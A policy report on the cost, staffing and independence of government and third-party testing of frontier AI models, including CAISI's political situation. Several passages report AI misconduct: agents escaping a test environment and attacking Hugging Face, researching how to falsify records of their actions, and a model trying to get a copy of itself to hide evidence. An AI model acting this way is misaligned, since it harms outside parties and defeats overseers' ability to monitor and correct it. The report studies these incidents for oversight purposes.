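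Running the model can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each attempt at a hacking task was limited to 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average, and never more than $60. Irregular limited its attempts to 1,000 turns, or steps, and paid from under $1 to nearly $100 for each. At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which is less than the cost of employing one person for half a week.

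*EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running a leading model once through a public set of software engineering tasks can cost more than $2,200. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that such bills can shut out small academic groups. These costs matter much less to a government or an established evaluator.

The cost of secure computing is also mostly staff. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, the tokens cost less than £1,000 in total. It cost under £150 for one model to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. But AISI needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the serious findings.

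Testing also burdens developers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer tests take more time from the employees who oversee them and may delay a release.

### Why a cheap test can mislead

In early July 2026 AISI published a briefing on how much a model's score depends on the computing power it can use during a test. The researchers raised the token budget in stages and recorded how many tasks each model had solved at each level. For the hacking results, ten models each made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

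AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model solved about 8% of the hacking tasks until it had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, it was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A government that paid for only the smaller test would greatly underestimate how close the models are to carrying out a long attack.

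A low token limit can understate a model's ability, mainly because longer tasks use more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and evaluators can't tell from the score whether the model lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

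A low token limit can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind much of the briefing, reports that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to find their limits.

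Extra tokens didn't help on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget of about 16,000 tokens. A test can also give a model help it wouldn't normally have. In the hacking tests, AISI's software showed models whether they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Such feedback is less realistic for the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right and by 9 without it.

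A contract should therefore specify the token budget and require scores at several budget levels. Otherwise, a contractor on a fixed price has a reason to stop early and keep the savings. A researcher's note from METR (2026) suggests that reporting the raw score alone is enough if extra spending barely changes it.

Evaluators can also save money by skipping runs that would add little information. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that its optstop tool cut 57% to 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks without changing the estimates. A government would probably save less on its most expensive tests, since it may plan only ten attempts.

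### How much testing there is to do

Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least 12 major models between February and September 2026, counting paired models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), a comparison of leading models, adds four more: GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7. With GLM-5.2, the total is at least 17. This count excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, so two models a month, or 24 a year, is a reasonable planning figure.

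The AI Security Institute tests models for hacking, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous behaviour and effects on society, and it also tests safeguards. Testing 24 models a year in all five areas would take 120 separate evaluations.

Some releases need only a quick check. Anthropic described Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as no more capable overall than its best existing models. But this was its own judgement, and it rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Rather than rely on the company's judgement, a government could use AISI's tiers of testing to decide which releases need more than a quick check.

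Testers often have very little time before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists known access times. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so small errors are possible.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release; three weeks of testing |
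| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Only METR's access to GPT-5 came close to that length. Three working days is barely enough to run AISI's automated tests, and not enough to check and report the results as well.

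Testers sometimes get no time to test a model before release. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, according to a Financial Times report described in Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). AISI had access to GPT-5.5 but couldn't verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

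Outside evaluators also face time limits. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Speed depends mostly on having tests, secure computing and an agreement with the developer ready before the model arrives. Either a permanent public team or a contractor on a standing agreement can do that.

AISI comes closest to meeting this demand. It averaged about 15 models a year in its first two years, though it may not have tested each one for every risk. METR has produced 15 reports in total. Neither has shown that it can test 24 models a year in all five areas.

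CAISI's cost per test can't be calculated from its record. Its $15 million budget is for fiscal 2026 alone and also pays for work on standards and other duties. Its "more than 40" evaluations are a running total that NIST gave in May 2026, and they probably span three fiscal years, because CAISI's first agreements with developers date from August 2024. Dividing the budget by that total gives at most $375,000 per evaluation, which is meaningless because the two figures cover different periods and work.

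### When a permanent team becomes cheaper

Suppose a government wants to test models thoroughly in one risk area, such as hacking, and testing each model takes four people three weeks. Every figure in this example is an assumption except IFP's staff cost, which is published.

| | Permanent team | Tests bought singly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per year | $3.5 million for ten staff, plus $1 million for secure computing and new tests | $700,000 for two government staff who specify and check the work |
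| Cost per model | $50,000 for tokens and expert graders | $300,000 |

The contractor's $300,000 consists of $180,000 for 12 person-weeks, the same $50,000 for tokens and graders, and $70,000 for set-up. The weekly rate of $15,000 per person is about twice the middle of METR's advertised salary range, which allows for overheads and weeks without work.

Testing N models a year costs $4.5 million + $50,000 × N with a permanent government team and $700,000 + $300,000 × N with outside evaluators. The two costs are equal at 15.2 models (3.8 million ÷ 250,000), so the permanent team is cheaper for 16 or more models a year.

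| Models a year | Permanent team | Bought singly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $4.9 million | $3.1 million |
| 16 | $5.3 million | $5.5 million |
| 24, evenly spaced | $5.7 million | $7.9 million |
| 24, in groups of four | $8.5 million | $7.9 million |

The contractor's price is the weakest assumption, because no public contract shows the cost of testing a new model from start to finish. If the contractor charged $200,000 per model, the government team would need to test 26 models a year to be cheaper, but at $450,000 it would need to test only 10. The comparison also depends on how many releases need a thorough test. If only 12 of the 24 do, the contractor would cost $4.3 million and the team $5.1 million.

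The last row of the table shows the cost when models arrive four at a time. If models are evenly spaced, a new one arrives about every two weeks, so no more than two tests overlap. Eight of the team's ten people can run those tests while the other two build new ones. If four models arrive at once, the government needs 16 people to run tests and two to build them. This raises the fixed cost to $7.3 million, and the team becomes cheaper than outside evaluators only at 27 models a year.

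Model releases bunch together. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 on 28 May, followed by cards for Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol four days before the Sonnet 5 card. In April, SecureBio was still testing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Contractors can't easily avoid this problem, because their other clients include the developers releasing those models, who want testers in the same weeks as the government. If a contractor charged 25% more because of this overlapping demand, buying 24 tests in groups of four would cost $9.7 million. The larger public team would then be cheaper for 21 or more models.

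The government could also keep the team of ten and pay contractors to test the models the team has no time for. If models were released four at a time, the team would test 12 and contractors the other 12. This would cost about $8.7 million, close to the cost of the other options, and the team would have time between releases to build tests and check the contractors' work.

Testing 24 evenly spaced models a year with five permanent teams, one for each risk area, would cost about $28.5 million. That is about a third of AISI's implied annual budget, but almost twice what CAISI had for fiscal 2026.

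### Several evaluators or one?

Specialists can cover risks that a general hacking or biology team might miss. METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol drew on information from OpenAI about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that a conventional test before release can't show whether future models are learning to evade monitoring. Finding that out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, so adding hacking testers during release week wouldn't help.

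A second evaluator can also catch the first one's mistakes. AISI and Irregular used separate private tasks, and both found that newer models kept improving with larger budgets. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because a flaw in one set of tasks is unlikely to affect the other.

But using several evaluators duplicates a lot of work. OpenAI lists outside hacking evaluations of GPT-5.5 by Irregular, CAISI and AISI, and each group needed access, working tools and the developer's attention. At the price in the example, two extra evaluators would add $600,000 per model for one risk area.

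Their scores may not be comparable either. AISI set its limit in tokens and Irregular in turns, so if their success rates differ, a reader can't tell whether the tasks, the limits or the testers' skill caused it. A government could ask every evaluator to run a small shared set of tasks with the same token limits, and let each choose the rest of its tests.

Each additional evaluator also gives attackers another possible way in. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole a key to its account for public models, after a flaw left a researcher's app open to the internet for several days. The attacker could also have accessed some sensitive model outputs, though METR believes this didn't happen. AISI's platform had a serious weakness too, so keeping all the work inside government doesn't remove the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts and interfaces that let evaluators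 study a model without holding its weights.

For most releases, one thorough test per risk area is probably enough. A second is worth paying for when the first result is surprising or close to a level that would trigger action. The government should also repeat a few randomly chosen tests that had reassuring results, because a test that misses a dangerous ability will produce a reassuring result.

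## Are outside evaluators independent when government pays them?

Repeating a test is a useful check only if the second evaluator is free to report unfavorable results. Government funding makes that easier, but pay is only one of four ways an evaluator can depend on others.

A funder can stop paying an evaluator, and whoever grants access can withhold the next unreleased model. The organization that selects the evaluator can pick a lenient one without asking for a lenient report. Anyone who might offer the evaluator work later also has some influence over it now.

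When a government pays for a test, the developer no longer controls the evaluator's fee. If the government also chooses the evaluator, the developer can't look for a friendly one. But in Britain and the US, the developer still decides whether to give the evaluator access. The evaluator's interest in future work also becomes more complicated, because it now wants another government contract and may want developers as clients too.

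### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on a randomised trial that tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Gujarat makes its more polluting factories submit a pollution audit every year. Its High Court created the scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

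Under the old scheme's safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

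The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
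- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, to see how honest those audits were. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors' and colleges' results differed most for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit and the colleges found 59%.

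The new package cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution at the plants they hadn't chosen. So the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from attracting more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

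The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for the bonus alone. The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if the backcheckers began colluding with the auditors.

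### What carries over to AI

The central pool held money raised for the study, so the trial shows what happens when someone other than the audited company pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whose work nobody checks can take the extra money and keep inventing readings. A government that pays AI evaluators but lets developers choose them, and never repeats any of their tests, shouldn't expect results like Gujarat's.

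A government could copy most of the package by picking the evaluator, fixing the fee in advance and having its own scientists repeat some of the tests without warning. If an evaluator knows that AISI may rerun one test in five, but not which ones, it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

But repeating an AI test is much harder than repeating a pollution reading. The colleges used the same equipment as the auditors, in the same place. Repeating a thorough hacking test takes several people a few weeks. If each test costs $300,000, rerunning five out of 24 would cost $1.5 million a year for that risk alone.

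The second result may also be hard to interpret, because if AISI gets a higher score than the evaluator did, the evaluator may have been lenient or may have had a smaller token budget or weaker tools. Alarming findings are easier to check than reassuring ones. A government scientist can check a report that a model broke into a practice network by reading the transcript, but to check a report that the model failed, the scientist has to try to make it succeed.

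Copying the accuracy bonus would be risky. A second pollution reading is a good guide to the truth, but nobody knows an AI model's true ability, so a bonus for matching AISI's score would reward an evaluator for repeating AISI's mistakes.

Random assignment needs more evaluators than AI testing has. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Only a handful of organisations can test a leading AI model for hacking or scheming, and most of them already work with the main developers. A government would have to choose evaluators itself and check them for conflicts of interest. It should probably assign each evaluator to the same developer for a few years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

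The biggest difference is that the audit was mandatory for the factories. A plant that didn't file one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten filed nothing in a given year, and the researchers saw signs that especially dirty plants were among them. An American or British developer with an alarming model risks no such penalty for turning an evaluator away. The plants that cleaned up also had reason to fear a regulator, while developers in those two countries mostly don't when CAISI or AISI reports a bad result.

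### The evaluators' money and their record in 2026

METR, Apollo and Irregular are funded differently. METR takes no payment from developers and is funded mainly by donations, including about $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. Apollo began in 2023 on philanthropic grants. Its current terms with OpenAI protect unfavourable findings from redaction.

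Irregular is a commercial company that works for leading developers. In September 2025 it announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI, the kind of overlap that EU rules require the Commission to consider before it appoints an expert. Irregular's two 2024 contracts with the British government came to about £753,000, or roughly $1 million, which is too little to make the company depend on Britain or to end its dependence on developers.

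METR's work on the Hugging Face incident shows how much pressure evaluators can face even when nobody pays them. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models went against the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the models' behaviour.

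According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three evaluators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. It also gave them more than a thousand transcripts.

OpenAI still set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates the investigators could cover, and the terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR could describe the general terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

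METR published some very unflattering findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. But it disclosed in a footnote that it hadn't wanted to discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future. It said "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

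That admission is the best available evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR had no fee to lose, but it needed OpenAI's goodwill for later investigations, and it says this affected how it handled the report. Government funding could have covered the computing credits without reducing that pressure.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI released its findings on the same day as METR. METR's account was the more independent of the two, because OpenAI had drawn on METR's work for its report, while METR hadn't seen OpenAI's before publication.

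A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law requiring that investigators get access after serious incidents like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

METR also wants more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR considers necessary, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run every model involved. Investigators would also need to search the training data for similar behaviour. The developer has to agree to all of this, however well funded the investigator is.

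Evaluators who depend on access can still criticise a developer. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before. One case can't show that criticism is safe for evaluators, and Anthropic may have valued a reviewer with a reputation for bluntness. But the case counts against the idea that every harsh review ends the relationship.

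Irregular was involved in misconfigured hacking tests in which Anthropic's models reached real companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of critics' complaints about Anthropic. According to the list, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had bad goals, and later backed away from that claim.

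If a test goes wrong because of its setup, whoever configured it looks careless, but if the model was at fault, the developer has a more worrying product. So neither the developer nor an evaluator that took part is well placed to decide which was to blame. A government that pays for dangerous tests should have somebody else investigate accidents, as AISI planned to do by asking METR to review AISI's own accident that July.

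### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and whom they would report to.

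On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

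METR can publish its assessments without approval, and Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than the ones METR accepted for the Hugging Face investigation. They also took some bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

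Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is building three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without permission.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. But the evaluators it chose include Accenture, which in December 2025 announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. A consultancy that sells services built on a model has a reason not to alarm buyers about it.

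If METR keeps to its policy of taking no payment, its donors are covering the salaries of the six people inside Anthropic. At the salaries METR advertises, that would cost $1.5 million to $2.7 million a year. A government could easily afford this, and paying it would make the arrangement less dependent on donors. But Anthropic would still have chosen METR and could still take back the laptops.

| What the evaluator depends on | Developer hires it | METR inside Anthropic | Government hires it, access voluntary | Government hires it, access required by law |
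|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Developer | METR's donors | Government | Government |
| Selection | Developer | Developer | Government | Government |
| Access | Developer | Developer | Developer | Government |
| Future work | Developer | Developer | Government and any developers it hopes to work for | Government and any developers it hopes to work for |

The main criticism of the pledges is that developers can still limit access or end the arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators worry about the influence this gives developers. OpenAI followed with its own agreements in November, and they have drawn similar complaints.

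According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But the arrangement lacks a safeguard that bank supervision has. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, gets most of its money from mandatory bank fees, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home. Money from the inspected company threatens inspectors' independence less when the company has no say over who inspects it.

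Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks are inspected by whole teams using procedures established over decades. Six researchers, he says, will struggle just to keep up with Anthropic's internal documents. He sees the arrangement as a pilot, which seems about right.

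Even good publication terms don't guarantee that outsiders can check the work. In November METR published a separate analysis, begun before the embedded team, which found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that heavy redactions made METR's conclusions harder to verify. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would help others speed up too. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR, regardless of who pays its staff.

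Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A government contract wouldn't make them less afraid. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trusted that the interviews were private.

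### Would a paid evaluator protect the government?

An evaluator that depends on government contracts could become as lenient toward the government as other evaluators are toward developers. Many AI tests are unlikely to embarrass officials. The temptation to be lenient is strongest when a department has already bought the model being tested, or when the government's own testers have made a mistake. If METR got half its income from AISI, for example, readers would have good reason to doubt its review of AISI's accident.

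The reported concern so far is about government employees, not contractors. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that some critics fear CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to please the tech industry. Officials could silence a contractor with no right to publish just as easily, by keeping its report to themselves. The public might then believe that an independent evaluator had found nothing wrong, when it had complained in private.

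Most existing contracts are probably too small to make evaluators much less independent. The EU's weapons contract comes to about €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations that share it. A bigger programme would give the government more influence. If a government bought 24 tests a year from one evaluator at $300,000 each, it would pay $7.2 million, enough to employ about 20 people at $350,000 each. An evaluator with 40 staff could lose half of them if that contract ended.

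The pressure can also favour alarming results. Officials who want a larger testing budget may welcome a frightening report, and so may a contractor whose next contract comes out of that budget. The Gujarat trial dealt only with auditors who understated a problem, so it offers little evidence about how to restrain evaluators who exaggerate.

Governments could offer contractors the terms that Anthropic gave METR. The contractor could publish without approval, officials could redact only classified information and trade secrets, and the contractor could publicly object to a redaction. This would be harder in the EU, where experts appointed under the AI Act must follow professional secrecy rules. Multi-year funding would also help, especially if the office that decides on renewal isn't one the evaluator may have to criticise.

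An evaluator can protect itself by limiting how much of its income comes from any one client. SecureBio has had contracts with both CAISI and the EU, so a dispute with one wouldn't necessarily end all its government work.

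## How far can politicians steer or silence a government testing team?

Unlike an evaluator with several clients, CAISI belongs to a single government, which chooses its director, sets its duties, controls what it publishes and decides whether to use its results. The Trump administration used all of these powers in 2026. Many of the details come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so parts of this account are much less certain than others.

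### Who runs CAISI

Collin Burns became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House made him leave four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a June Wall Street Journal report.

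Burns's past job created a conflict of interest, but he could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic and still overseen tests of other developers' models.

His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation but gave no reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that an unnamed department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. That may be true, but nobody seems to have said so publicly when Fall started.

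Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI, and AP reported on 8 November that it still had no permanent head. Leaving a post empty is a less visible way to weaken a team than firing its director. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so he has less time than a full-time director would to argue for CAISI inside the government.

### What CAISI may publish

In May the Commerce Department took down its announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer. Unnamed people told the Journal that the White House had ordered the removal while officials finished the June executive order on testing. The agreements seem to have survived, since in July Reuters still described CAISI as testing Microsoft's and xAI's models. So the deletion probably hid the testing from the public without stopping it.

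In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop releasing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. When asked about the instruction, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in the part of her reply that the Journal printed.

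CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the instruction, so AP's November report that it has stopped publishing its research is slightly overstated. The Kimi K3 assessment is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The Kimi K3 report included results for American models but withheld their names, so readers could not tell which ones scored highly. One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the unnamed American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models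 by a wide margin*.

CAISI may have left out the names for an ordinary reason, such as confidentiality terms in its agreements with developers. Even before June, most of its recent publications were about Chinese models, so the halt may have changed less than it seemed from the headlines. But a government that publishes mainly on its rivals' models gives the public a misleading picture, even if every assessment is accurate.

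### What CAISI looks for, and who hears about it

Officials can avoid having to suppress a finding by never asking for the test. In March NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Searching American models for dangerous abilities fits under secure deployment, but it isn't a focus area of its own.

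The duties on CAISI's NIST web page are clearer about testing, but they don't mention loss of control over AI agents, the year's most public problem. CAISI could still study it, because the risks listed are only examples. None of these duties are in law, so the administration can rewrite them at any time.

In October the administration began changing whom CAISI's leaders report to. It planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, according to an unnamed White House official quoted by The Information and relayed by CNA. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House had a say in running CAISI before the June halt.

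On 8 November AP cited two unnamed former officials who said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about CAISI. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal transfer because there may be no written record of who can give CAISI's scientists orders.

### Whether anyone acts on the results

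Early in the summer the administration forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, even those living in the US, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence.

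That conclusion is plausible but hard to check. The officials may have read CAISI's results and decided that trade or diplomacy mattered more, which is their decision to make. Outsiders can't tell whether the officials overruled the scientists, misunderstood them or never consulted them, because the officials published neither the results nor their reasoning.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators complained about what they called a "black-box" process for restricting models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that foreign customers might switch to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without warning. They wanted a public process set out in law.

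The administration instead created a new group to coordinate AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its vice chair is Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Later that month, Kupor said the group was considering outside auditors who would report to company boards, with officials able to verify compliance. "We're not just going to sit around", he said, and wait for companies to report that they had done their work (MeriTalk).

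CAISI would be an obvious choice to do that verification, but its role is unclear. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met companies that had signed the September safety accord. They also repeated a government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat. The White House statement, as reported by CNA, doesn't say who made the assessment or how. The public would have more reason to trust it if it came from CAISI or the NSA rather than from political appointees.

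### The case for closeness

Moving testers closer to the White House could help them. While CAISI reported through the Commerce Department, it tested an important model and apparently had little say in what happened next. The official who spoke to The Information blamed poor coordination with Commerce and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make AI decisions. Supporters of the move told AP it could also bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

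Working closely with the White House also risks letting it influence CAISI's testing. An official who works beside the president's advisers soon learns which results they would welcome. The best sign that this closeness was helping would be officials citing a CAISI test to explain a decision. So far, CAISI has published less as the White House has become more involved.

Security agencies have good reasons to want some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model attacks a particular kind of network could help criminals before defenders have fixed the weakness. A short pause in publishing while agencies agreed on rules for classified testing would also be reasonable. But the administration finished its framework for that testing on 3 August, and CAISI stayed silent about American models into November. Fear of helping attackers justifies delaying a report or removing its details, but not hiding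 that a test took place.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told AP that appointing intelligence and defence officials to the Super Intelligence Force frames model safety as a security matter for the executive branch to decide in secret. He said this leaves less attention for privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

Some of the pressure on CAISI came from people who wanted less testing rather than more secrecy. The Journal reported that David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, had warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation. A testing team can therefore face pressure both from security officials who want to control its findings and from economic advisers who don't want those findings to delay products.

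Senator Budd addressed his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, the two officials who later gained CAISI's senior staff. According to his office, he supported a strong role for the NSA and didn't ask the White House to reverse the executive order. He praised CAISI's published work on DeepSeek, which he said helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. That argument suited a White House focused on China, and the administration allowed two more reports on Chinese models.

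OpenAI supported CAISI too, calling in early June for it to have more money and responsibilities. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the unit could do sophisticated testing. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this because it already worked with CAISI, whereas security officials with new powers might delay its releases, as happened with GPT-5.6. A testing team that needs companies to defend it from its own government will find it harder to criticise them, though OpenAI's support doesn't make CAISI soft on developers.

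### AISI is close to ministers too

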